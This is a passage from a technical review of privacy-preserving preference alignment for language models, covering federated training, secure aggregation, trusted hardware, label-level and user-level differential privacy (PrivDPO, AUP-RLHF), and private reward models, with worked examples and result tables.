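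Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the threshold to 0.99 to keep the adaptive rule active longer. They tested three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on countries in GlobalOpinionQA and US demographic groups in OpinionQA. They report that APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over averaging. The 28% comes from the ranking task, where the worst-served groups had these Borda scores.

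| Dataset and model | Original model | Fine-tuned on majority answers | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma 2 2B | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | **0.461** |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | **0.487** |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | **0.429** |
| OpinionQA, Gemma 2 2B | 0.255 | **0.318** | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
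| OpinionQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.270 | **0.294** | 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.218 | **0.239** | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The 28% comes from the first row, where 0.461 is 28% more than 0.359. But averaging had left the worst-served country worse off than it was with the original model, and APPA's gain over the original model was only 6%. With each of the three models, APPA was the best method for the worst-served country but not for the worst-served US group. With two of the models, that US group did slightly better before any reinforcement learning.

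When the models stated percentages instead, APPA beat averaging for the worst-served group by 2% to 4% with Gemma and Llama, and by about 15% with Qwen on GlobalOpinionQA. The results have no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, tested the adaptive rule on a very different task, answering questions about images. Their three clients specialised in diagrams, in books, maps and posters, and in the positions of objects. Training with the adaptive rule lowered the model's accuracy from 62% to 48%. Lu and colleagues' own method, which sends each answer to the one client that seems best suited to judge it, reached 70%. Because the clients differed in expertise rather than values, the result is weak evidence about political disagreement, but it does show that combining everyone's scores can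 do harm when some clients are poor judges.

### Predictions as targets

In the APPA experiments, both the training rewards and the final scores compare the language model with PluralLLM's predictions of what each group thinks. Srewa and colleagues use predictions because no country answered every question. But if the predictor is wrong about Nigeria, say, the language model learns the error and then gets a high score for repeating it. Such errors are likely to be larger for groups that supplied little data, which are often the groups a fairness rule is supposed to help. Scoring the final model on questions each group answered would show how much closer it had moved to the groups' actual views.

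The test also doesn't measure steering. The prompt refers to what "a typical group" would choose without naming one, so the model learns one compromise for everybody. For example, no single percentage can match both Republicans and Democrats on abortion. To answer for one group, a developer would have to use that group's predictions directly or name the group in the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues do.

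### A shared start and a personal finish

Federated learning can also produce a separate model for each client. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats each person as a client. The study simulated 40 users, split equally into four groups, one for each combination of preferred explanation level (elementary or PhD) and tone (humorous or serious). A reward model built by federated averaging predicted 50% of their choices, no better than chance. After ten training steps on each user's own data, the resulting personal models predicted 93%. Reward models trained centrally for each of the four groups reached 91%, and one trained on everyone's pooled data reached 52%.

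Kim and colleagues explain that the model learns from all users' data to tell a funny answer from a serious one, while the users' opposite tastes cancel out. The averaged model therefore has no strong preference, and a few training steps are enough to shift it either way. When the groups are unequal, the tastes don't fully cancel, so the model leans towards the majority and minority users find it harder to change. They address this by sorting users into groups during training and sampling the groups equally. But each simulated user supplied over a thousand perfectly consistent choices, far more than most real users would.

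In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) go further in keeping the personal part of the model private. Clients share a base model, but each has a small add-on that never leaves its device. This design predicted each client's preferences about as well as ordinary federated DPO, so the privacy didn't seem to reduce accuracy much, but personalisation didn't clearly improve it either.

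Other personalised designs give the server more information. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts variational preference learning, which represents each user's tastes as a hidden vector. The users' choices stay on their devices, but the server collects an average vector from each client, sorts the clients into clusters and sends each client its cluster assignment. A user's cluster could therefore reveal that she belongs with people who made the same choice about abortion, even if the server never sees her choice.

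### Who holds the data inside a group?

PluralLLM and APPA treat a whole country or demographic group as one client, so someone must first collect the members' answers and calculate what share chose each option. In the experiments, Pew and other survey organisations had already done this and published the results, so there was no private data to protect.

A patients' association or a trade union might play this role. Members may trust it more than they trust an AI company, and a breach would expose one group's data instead of every group's. But a small association may have weaker security than a large company, and a court can order it to produce records too.

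Many of the groups in these studies have no organisation that represents them or holds their preferences. APPA's US groups, for example, include men, people in the South and people who earn at least $100,000. The groups also overlap, so a conservative Protestant man's answers would have to be in at least three clients' files. Federated learning would require someone to build new collections of sensitive data for groups like these.

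### What the server can still work out

A group's rewards can reveal its views almost exactly. For a question with two options, APPA's Wasserstein reward is 1 minus the gap between the model's percentage and the group's predicted percentage. Suppose the server sends the Republican client the answer that 0% of people want abortion to be legal. If the client predicts 36%, it returns a reward of 0.64, and the server can subtract this from 1 to get the group's figure. The server can do the same for a question the group has never answered, because the client uses the predictor to estimate the group's answer. An honest server wouldn't choose its answers this way, but the ordinary rewards it receives during training contain much of the same information.

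To some extent this is unavoidable, since the server has to learn what groups want to train a model that suits them. Members of a large group whose views are already public may not mind, but a group made up of one clinic's patients may mind a great deal.

Model updates can leak training data as well. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reports an attack that reconstructs training text from the updates that clients share, even when they train only a small add-on to a language model. Reconstructing text from PluralLLM's updates is probably harder, because its predictor works with embeddings and clients train for several steps before sending an update. But the survey questions are public, so an attacker would need to recover only the percentages.

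Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki don't test any attack or prove any limit on leakage in the three papers. They base their case for privacy on the raw data staying with the groups, although in *PluralLLM* they acknowledge that attackers might infer sensitive information from shared parameters. Fan and colleagues say more openly that a formal guarantee, or protection against advanced attacks, would require an addition such as differential privacy.

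Lu and colleagues tested attacks on their image system. They assumed a malicious server could see the clients' rewards and the updates to the small network that decides which client judges each answer. A membership inference test based on the rewards had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51, which is no better than chance. An attempt to reconstruct clients' images from the updates produced nothing recognisable.

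These results are encouraging, but the tests were narrow. The membership attack was simple and checked only the gap between a client's rewards for two answers. It tested whether a client had trained on a particular pair, not whether an attacker could learn the client's preferences, which the rewards are designed to reveal. The updates also came from a network that learns which client an input belongs to, so they may contain little information about preferences.

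### Secure aggregation

Several existing techniques could close some of these gaps, though PluralLLM and APPA use none of them. Secure aggregation lets a server add up numbers from many clients without seeing any one client's number. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its own number and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 10, A and C on 7, and B and C on 4, the server receives the following:

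| Client | Real value | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 + 10 + 7 = 20 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 10 + 4 = −1 |
| C | 4 | 4 − 7 − 4 = −7 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 |

The individual messages look random, but the secret numbers cancel in the sum. Real systems use very large random numbers and can recover if a client drops out.

Federated averaging needs only sums, so secure aggregation would suit PluralLLM. Each country would multiply its parameters by its weight before masking them. The same method would work for averaging rewards. The minimum rule is harder to protect because the lowest reward can't be computed from a sum.

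The adaptive rule's formula also consists of sums, so a server could favour badly served groups without learning which groups they are. Each group could keep its own running score. The groups could use secure aggregation to add up the terms in the denominator of $\alpha_g$, compute their own weights from the total, and then add up the terms $e^{\alpha_g r_g}$ in the same way. The fairness index needs only the sum of the rewards and the sum of their squares. This would take extra rounds of messages, and APPA does not propose or test it.

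Secure aggregation protects little when there are few clients. With only two, each can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. Secure aggregation also rules out methods in which the server needs individual clients' vectors, such as Koo and colleagues' clustering.

### Training on phones

If each person's phone is a client, nobody has to pool the members' data. Google already trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way. Preferences are harder to learn on a phone, because most people make few explicit comparisons and reward models are large. Kim and colleagues used a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, partly because clients have limited computing power.

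A group predictor such as GPO's wouldn't require the phones to train anything, because it works from the share of the group that chose each answer, which secure aggregation can supply. Each phone would send a masked 1 for "legal" or a masked 0 for "illegal", and the server would add these up to find that, say, 360 of 1,000 members chose "legal". But someone would still need to know which phones belong to the group, and membership may itself be the sensitive fact.

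### Trusted hardware

Another option is to pool the data inside a processor that prevents even its owner from reading the data. The processor encrypts the program's memory and produces a signed statement of which program is running. A phone can check this statement against a published version of the program before sending any data. The program could then compute any aggregation rule, including the minimum, and release only the result.

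Companies have begun to use this approach on a large scale. In 2025, Google described using protected servers to find new words that Gboard users type, without letting its engineers see what any one person wrote. That year, Meta introduced a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced one for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple has run its own since 2024. None of these systems learns which chatbot replies a group prefers, but the technology could probably be adapted to do so.

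Users have to trust the makers of the hardware, whose protections can fail. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with inexpensive equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most outsiders but not the company that runs the data centre. Even perfect hardware protects the data only during the computation. If the resulting predictor has memorised a small group's answers, anyone who obtains it can look for traces of those answers.

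## Can training hide which answer a person preferred?

Adding randomness to training limits what a finished model reveals about its training data, which federated learning and protected hardware don't do. The amount needed depends on what has to stay secret. If the only secret is which of two answers a person preferred, the developer can hide each choice fairly well and still get a model nearly as good as an unprotected one.

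### What preference privacy covers

Preference privacy is differential privacy for the choice alone. Let $t$ be a record with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and let $t'$ be the same record with the choice reversed. Jiang and colleagues, who formalised the idea for DPO, require that no update to the model be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with one of these records as with the other. The attacker may know everything in the record except the choice, and may see the finished model and every version saved during training. This is a form of label privacy, an older idea for datasets with public inputs and sensitive labels.

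Label privacy suits the dataset of Reddit summaries, where only the choice is private, and surveys, where the questions are public and only the answers are sensitive. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies it to the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, politics and gender. Label privacy doesn't suit chatbot logs whose prompts also reveal sensitive information.

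### Noise in every direction

DP-SGD is the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. Each record produces a gradient, a list with one number per model parameter that shows how to change the model to fit that record better. DP-SGD shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length, which limits the influence of each record, and then adds random noise to every number in the list. This protects the whole record, including text that may already be public.

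DP-SGD also adds a lot of noise. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and that square root is about 55,000 for a model with 3 billion parameters, while the length of each record's gradient stays capped. Jiang and colleagues tried DP-SGD on Qwen2.5-3B with the Anthropic-HH conversations and a budget of $\varepsilon = 16$. They measured reward accuracy, the share of unseen pairs for which training favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. Ordinary DPO reached 64% and DP-SGD 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The model therefore lost most of what ordinary DPO learned, even though a budget of 16 guarantees almost no privacy, since it lets an observer's odds change by a factor of nearly 9 million. Training also took six times as long, because DP-SGD handles each record's gradient separately.

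The comparison may be a little unfair to DP-SGD, because Jiang and colleagues used batches of 64 records, and by their own formula doubling the batch size would halve the noise. But Qi and colleagues also found that changing labels at random gave lower errors than DP-SGD at most budgets. Some of those budgets were too large to protect anyone. At $\varepsilon = 9$, their method changes fewer than one label in 2,000 on a question with four options, so on average it would change less than one of their 1,500 labels.

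### How flipped labels bias DPO

Randomised response hides only which answer a person preferred, by flipping some choices before training. Problems arise if a developer then runs ordinary DPO on the resulting labels.

Leaving aside the learning rate, one record moves the model by $\beta\psi v$, where

$$v = \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

is the direction that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The number $\psi$, which Jiang and colleagues call the preference intensity, is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. If the model is 70% sure of the right choice, $\psi$ is 0.3. As the model learns, $\psi$ shrinks and the steps get smaller.

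If the label is reversed, the record moves the model by $\beta(\psi - 1)v$ instead, which is a step backwards. With a flipping probability of $q$, the average multiplier is

$$(1-q)\,\psi + q\,(\psi - 1) = \psi - q$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, $q$ is about 0.27, so a record with $\psi = 0.3$ moves the model by 0.03 on average instead of 0.3. The average step falls to zero once the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 73%, and above that the flipped labels pull the probability back down. Training therefore pulls the model towards 73% even if everybody prefers the same answer. More data doesn't help, because the error doesn't average out.

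### One random number for each pair

The two possible steps, $\beta\psi v$ and $\beta(\psi-1)v$, lie along the same line. Given the current model, the text of the record fixes that line, and reversing the choice changes only the number in front of $v$. An observer who sees the step can therefore learn about the choice only from that number. PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues released in August 2026, randomises the number and leaves the direction alone. It replaces $\psi$ with

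$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \end{cases}$$

Without the two fractions added to and subtracted from $\psi$, this would be plain flipping. The fractions move the two outcomes further apart by exactly enough to remove the bias.

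Take $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\psi = 0.3$. The fraction $1/(e-1)$ is 0.582, which gives these multipliers:

| Multiplier of $v$ | Probability with the actual choice | Probability with the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.882 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| −1.282 | 26.9% | 73.1% |

With the actual choice, the average is $0.731 \times 0.882 - 0.269 \times 1.282 = 0.3$, as in ordinary DPO. If the person had preferred the other answer, the same two numbers would occur with their probabilities swapped. Each number is $0.731/0.269 = e \approx 2.72$ times as likely under one choice as under the other, which is the most the definition allows at $\varepsilon = 1$.

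Most individual steps are about three times too large, and more than a quarter go the wrong way, but they become useful when averaged. If 64 records like this one all pointed in the same direction, their average multiplier would typically be within about 0.12 of the correct 0.3.

In practice, PrivDPO multiplies each record's loss by $\tilde\psi/\psi$ before computing gradients, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for each record. For a 32-billion-parameter model, each of those gradients would take up more than 100 GB. Models are usually trained on the preferred answers before DPO, but that would reveal the choices, so Jiang and colleagues train equally on both answers instead.

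### An earlier correction that gives the same updates

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, had already corrected the same bias for a different reason. They wanted to train on data in which mistakes had flipped some labels at a known rate $q$. Their loss combines the DPO loss for the label as recorded with the loss for the opposite label:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-q)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{as recorded}) - q\,\mathcal{L}(\text{reversed})}{1-2q}$$

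Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the true labels. If we set $q$ to the flipping rate of randomised response, the gradient multiplier in the example above is 0.882 when the label survives and −1.282 when it flips. PrivDPO gives the same two multipliers with the same probabilities. So the bias comes from ignoring the flips during training, and a developer who knows the flipping rate can remove it. Jiang and colleagues compare PrivDPO with uncorrected flipping but not with this corrected loss.

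The match is useful because PrivDPO adds randomness on the developer's server, which still holds everyone's true choices. With the corrected loss, each user's device could randomly flip the choice before sending it. The developer would get updates with the same distribution without holding true choices that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

### How close PrivDPO comes to ordinary DPO

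Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on three datasets of 64,000 to 161,000 pairs each, using Pythia, Qwen and Llama models with about 3 billion parameters. The table shows reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, with reward margins in brackets. The margins measure how strongly training favoured the preferred answers.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | Reddit summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flipping, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 58.6% (0.04) | 63.8% (0.07) | 67.4% (0.12) |
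| PrivDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 59.4% (0.15) | 65.7% (0.30) | 68.2% (0.50) |
| Uncorrected flipping, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 60.3% (0.11) | 66.2% (0.15) | 70.4% (0.22) |
| PrivDPO, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 63.6% (0.32) | 67.1% (0.40) | 70.8% (0.54) |
| Ordinary DPO | 64.8% (0.39) | 67.5% (0.50) | 71.8% (0.68) |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, PrivDPO's accuracy was 0.2 to 2.7 points below ordinary DPO's at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 0.9 to 5.6 points below at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. It beat Duchi's mechanism and the piecewise mechanism, two general-purpose methods for adding unbiased noise to a number. Both allow $\psi$ to take any value between −1 and 1, so they add more noise than a choice between two values requires.

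Uncorrected flipping often trails PrivDPO by less than a point of accuracy, though its margins are far smaller. Accuracy varies by about that much between runs, and most of the figures come from a single run. Both results fit the arithmetic, because flipping makes every preference look weaker but leaves the more popular answer ahead. A developer who only needs a reward model to rank drafts might therefore lose little by skipping the correction.

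Correcting for the flipping matters more when the model writes the answers itself. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it chose PrivDPO's answers over those from uncorrected flipping in 56% to 79% of comparisons at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. It chose them over ordinary DPO's in 40% to 50%, where 50% would be a tie.

PrivDPO also works on larger models. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on Anthropic-HH, its accuracy with Qwen2.5-32B was 65.2%, compared with 55.5% for uncorrected flipping, and training took barely longer than ordinary DPO. Jiang and colleagues don't give ordinary DPO's accuracy for models above 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost to privacy at that size. All three datasets train a model towards one standard for everybody, so the tests don't show whether PrivDPO preserves the differences between groups.

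### What private labels cost in data

How much accuracy privacy must cost depends on who adds the noise. In the local model, each person's choice gets its noise before the developer sees it. In the central model, the developer holds the true choices and only has to protect what it releases. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, worked out the cost of each for a simple Bradley-Terry reward model with $d$ features and $n$ choices. Without privacy, the error in the estimated reward is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Local privacy adds about

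$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

and they prove that no local method can do substantially better. Central privacy adds a term that shrinks with $1/(\varepsilon n)$, which is much faster. With 10,000 choices, $\varepsilon = 1$ and the number of features left out, the ordinary error is about 0.01. Local privacy adds roughly half as much again, and central privacy about 0.0001.

PrivDPO has the disadvantages of both local and central privacy. Its noise hides the choice in every update, so it loses as much accuracy as local privacy, yet the developer still holds the raw data. The central method in the 2023 paper, which loses less accuracy, adds one random term to the whole training objective. Its privacy guarantee requires finding the exact minimum of that objective, which nobody can do for a large language model.

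The 2023 analysis also suggested that standard maximum-likelihood training would fail at strict budgets, which is why it proposed a corrected loss. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, first released in December 2025, show that the ordinary log loss is enough if the predictions allow for the flipping. At $\varepsilon = 1$, for instance, a model that expects 90% of people to prefer an answer should expect 68% of the noisy reports to favour it. Their bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one is the usual bound multiplied by

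$$c(\varepsilon) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices, so a developer needs about $c(\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data for the same accuracy.

| Privacy budget | Error multiplied by | Data needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 times as much |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.7 times as much |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 17 times as much |
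| 0.1 | 20 | 400 times as much |

These bounds describe how the penalty for privacy grows, but a developer can't use them to work out how many choices a real model needs. They also contain a factor that rises exponentially with the range of the rewards, and they rest on the assumption that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

Weng and colleagues found that private labels are also easier to sabotage. Corrupting a small share of the labels before the flipping does damage proportional to that share, but corrupting them afterwards does $c(\varepsilon)$ times as much, because the correction for flipping magnifies every report, including the fake ones. This is a weakness of flipping labels on users' devices, since someone with a modified app could skip that step and send false reports.

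### Where the guarantee stops

Preference privacy hides which answer a person preferred, but it doesn't protect the text of their prompt. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that preference datasets often include real users' prompts, and proposes replacing the records with synthetic ones. A language model answers public prompts, and reward models trained with differential privacy pick the preferred answers. The developer then trains on these synthetic pairs, which contain none of the users' own prompts. This could suit chatbot companies, though public prompts may not cover the subjects on which a particular group differs from everyone else.

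Preference privacy does not hide that a person took part. The direction of PrivDPO's updates still depends on the text of each pair, so a membership inference attack might detect that a pair was in the training data, even if it couldn't tell which answer the person preferred.

The stated budget also assumes that training uses each pair only once, as it did in all of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. PrivDPO draws new noise each time it uses a pair, so the budgets add up. Three passes at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total of 3, and an observer who started at 50% could become 95% sure of a choice, compared with 73% after one pass. Flipping the labels once, before training, avoids this. Weng and colleagues point out that anything a developer does with the flipped labels keeps the original guarantee, as long as nobody uses the true ones again. A developer could then make any number of passes with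 the corrected loss, but it couldn't use people's true choices to decide which version of the model to keep.

Richer feedback needs more noise. If users pick the best of four replies, randomised response extended to four options reports the true pick only 48% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers users who rank a list, and labels each item by whether it is among the top few. Moving one item into the top few pushes another out, which changes two labels. Each label therefore gets only half the privacy budget, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is correct 62% of the time instead of 73%.

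The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one label. Qi and colleagues trained on a region's typical answer to each survey question, but they reworded each question 20 times and seem to have drawn the noise separately for each version. If so, each answer appears in 20 noisy copies, and its real privacy budget is 20 times the stated one.

Budgets add up in the same way when one person makes many choices. In the earlier example of guessing a person's group from 67 choices about formality, flipping the choices with a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ per choice lowers the share of correct guesses only from about 79% to 65% if the groups split 55 to 45, and from 95% to 78% if they split 60 to 40. To keep the total budget for all 67 choices at 1, each choice would get a budget of about 0.015, and the reports would be true 50.4% of the time.

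## Can everything one person contributed be protected?

A privacy budget that looks strict for one choice can leave someone who made many with almost no protection, because the budgets add up. At ε = 0.05 per label, a user who labelled 100 pairs could have a total budget of 5 for anything that all her choices hint at, such as her religion. PrivDPO hides only the choices, so her prompts get no protection. Jiang and colleagues leave the protection of whole users to future work.

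### Four units of protection

Differential privacy compares two datasets, and the unit of protection is whatever differs between them. The example in the table is the invented user who asked how to tell her parents she had stopped going to church.

| Unit | What differs between the datasets | What this hides | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | One choice | Whether she preferred the advice to wait | Her question, and patterns across her choices |
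| Full record | One prompt with its answers and choice | That she asked this question | Patterns across her conversations |
| One user's labels | All her choices | What she tends to prefer | All her prompts |
| Whole user | Everything she contributed | That she contributed at all | What other people's data suggest about people like her |

Chatbot users need protection for at least the full record, because a prompt can identify its author. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing drugs for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but very few people fit the description.

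NIST wrote its guidelines to help organisations judge vendors' privacy claims, such as a promise that nobody could be re-identified from a database. A good first question about such a claim is which unit the stated ε applies to.

A guarantee for one record also gives a weaker guarantee for a user with several. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state the basic rule. If a procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for one record, then for a user with at most $k$ records it is private with

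$$\varepsilon_{\text{user}} = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_{\text{user}} = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

If each record is protected at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the rule gives a user with ten records ε = 10 and δ = 0.13. With 13 records, δ exceeds 1 and the rule no longer guarantees anything. Tighter rules exist for particular training methods, but the protection still weakens with each additional record.

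Real users contribute very unequal amounts. Chua and colleagues used about 240,000 emails written by employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. A per-email guarantee would give both people the same nominal ε, but the prolific sender would have much weaker protection overall.

### DP-SGD for records and for users

DP-SGD, the standard way to protect full records, clips long gradients and then adds noise. In each training step it draws a random batch of $B$ records, computes a gradient $g_i$ for each, and moves the model along

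$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Here $\|g_i\|$ is the length of the gradient and $C$ is the maximum length allowed. The noise is a separate random draw for every parameter, with a spread of $\sigma C$. Suppose a model has two parameters, a record's gradient is (3, 4), and $C$ is 1. The gradient has length 5, so DP-SGD shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). However unusual the record is, adding or removing it changes the sum by at most 1, and the developer can choose $\sigma$ so that the noise hides a change of that size. Random batches also help, because most steps don't use any given record.

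One way to extend this to users is to keep at most $k$ records from each person and add enough noise to mask all $k$. A larger $k$ retains more information but requires more noise. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. At ε = 1, perplexity was 35.7 with two emails per sender, 34.3 with five and 35.2 with ten. Without privacy protection, it was 19.5 with ten emails per sender.

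The other way is user-wise DP-SGD, which draws a batch of users instead of records, averages the gradients from several of each user's records, and clips that average before adding noise. Someone with 5,049 emails then has no more influence on a training step than someone with one. Since the clipping and noise apply to the whole gradient, the method protects the text as well as the labels.

### When users resemble one another

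*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* adapts user-level protection to preference data. Its method, AUP-RLHF, guarantees that changing every label one user gave would barely change the trained reward model. The privacy definition treats prompts and answers as public.

The obvious alternative is to flip labels at random and divide each person's privacy budget among their labels, but the estimated reward then becomes less accurate as each person contributes more data. If the number of users stays the same and each gives four times as many choices, the error roughly doubles, whereas it would halve without privacy protection.

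AUP-RLHF relies on the fact that averages vary less than individual values. If users have broadly similar tastes, the average gradient over 50 of one user's choices should lie close to the average over 50 of another's. Once all the gradients in a batch lie close together, swapping one user for another changes the overall average very little, so it takes less noise to hide the swap. Each training step works like this:

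1. The method draws a batch of users and averages each one's gradients.
2. It checks, with some noise added to the check, whether the averages mostly lie close together. If they don't, training stops.
3. It removes outliers. In a batch of 60, it keeps a user whose gradient lies near those of at least 40 users and drops one with fewer than 30 such neighbours. Someone with 35 has a 50% chance of staying.
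4. It averages the remaining gradients and adds noise in proportion to how tightly they cluster.

In theory, quadrupling the number of choices per user now halves the error that privacy causes. The table compares how much noise this method and user-wise DP-SGD add on the Reddit summaries.

| Budget | AUP-RLHF, 5 choices per user | User-wise DP-SGD, 5 choices | AUP-RLHF, 50 choices per user | User-wise DP-SGD, 50 choices |
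|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| ε = 3 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| ε = 8 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

AUP-RLHF needed about a sixth as much noise in the easiest case, but its advantage disappeared at ε = 1 with 50 choices per user. In this table, noise rises with the number of choices per user because each batch held a fixed number of records, so more choices from each user left fewer users to average over.

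AUP-RLHF's developers then trained Gemma 2 2B to write summaries, using 50 choices from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the same model before preference training. AUP-RLHF's summaries won 63% of comparisons at ε = 8 but 39% at ε = 3, so the private training had made the model worse at the lower budget. At both budgets, AUP-RLHF still beat label flipping, user-wise DP-SGD and capping the number of records, so none of the four methods improved the model at ε = 3. A budget of 8 is a weak guarantee, although it is a worst-case limit and real attacks may fall far short of it.

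The method might protect more than the labels covered by its privacy definition. It limits the influence of a user's whole gradient, which depends on the text as well as the labels, and the paper's privacy theorem puts the word "label" in brackets. But the paper claims protection only for the labels, and a developer who wanted to rely on broader protection would also have to keep users' prompts out of every other training stage.

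The assumption that users are alike is a bigger worry. Chua and colleagues tested the algorithm that AUP-RLHF builds on, using emails and book summaries, and concluded that its assumptions could be too restrictive for real applications. Steering towards groups is useful because people's tastes differ, so a method that discards outliers may exclude the people it was supposed to serve. The AUP-RLHF tests also gave every user the same number of choices, whereas the number of emails per user varies in the Enron data.

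### Making only the reward model private

Cho and Sun protect the full record, including its text, but add noise only when they train a reward model on the private records with DP-SGD. An ordinary public language model then generates several answers to each new prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score.

The second step uses no privacy budget because of a rule called post-processing. If a procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private, then so is $f(M(D))$ for any function $f$ that doesn't use the dataset $D$ again. The result of $f$ can't reveal more about $D$ than $M$'s output does, and the guarantee already limits what that output reveals. The developer can therefore use the reward model to score any number of answers, or to train any number of language models, without using more of the budget. The rule no longer applies if the developer goes back to the private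 records, for instance to train the language model on users' real prompts.

Noise also interferes less with training a reward model than a language model, because fewer parameters are trained. Cho and Sun left Gemma 2B unchanged and trained only a final layer of 2,049 parameters, which turns the model's internal state into a score. The versions of DPO and PPO they compared it with trained an add-on with 102,400 parameters. With a batch of 64 records and $C$ and σ both set to 1, the noise has a length of about 0.7 for the reward model and 5 for the add-on, while the average gradient can't be longer than 1 in either case.

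Clipping also distorts training less for a reward model than for DPO. In DPO, a gradient can become extremely large when the model gives an answer a very low probability, so DP-SGD may have to shrink many gradients and distort the direction of training. The gradient of a reward model's final layer has a fixed maximum length, so a developer can set $C$ to that maximum and clip almost nothing.

The training data consisted of 32,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred answer above the rejected one on 8,000 other pairs.

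| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model plus private PPO-style training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The gap between the methods is less certain than it looks because they were scored differently. For the two rival methods, Cho and Sun counted how often the trained language model gave the preferred answer a higher total probability than the rejected one. Long answers tend to have a lower total probability however good they are, and this score, unlike the usual one for DPO, doesn't subtract the starting model's probabilities. The 52% and 53% figures may therefore reflect answer length as much as the effect of training.

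The reward model's result is still encouraging. On the same dataset, Jiang and colleagues reached only 55% accuracy when they applied DP-SGD to a whole model with 3 billion parameters, even at ε = 16. Cho and Sun's accuracy hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, which suggests that it was limited mainly by what a single layer could learn rather than by the noise. A developer could perhaps tighten the privacy budget further without losing much accuracy.

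In a simulation, Cho and Sun checked how often private training left a model worse than it was at the start. With 1,000 records, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for departing from the starting model, this happened in all 30 runs of private DPO and in 2 of the 30 runs of their own method. With a weak penalty and only 100 records, their method failed more often, in 24 runs compared with 9 for private DPO. A weak penalty lets the model follow the reward closely, so errors in a poorly trained reward model do more harm.

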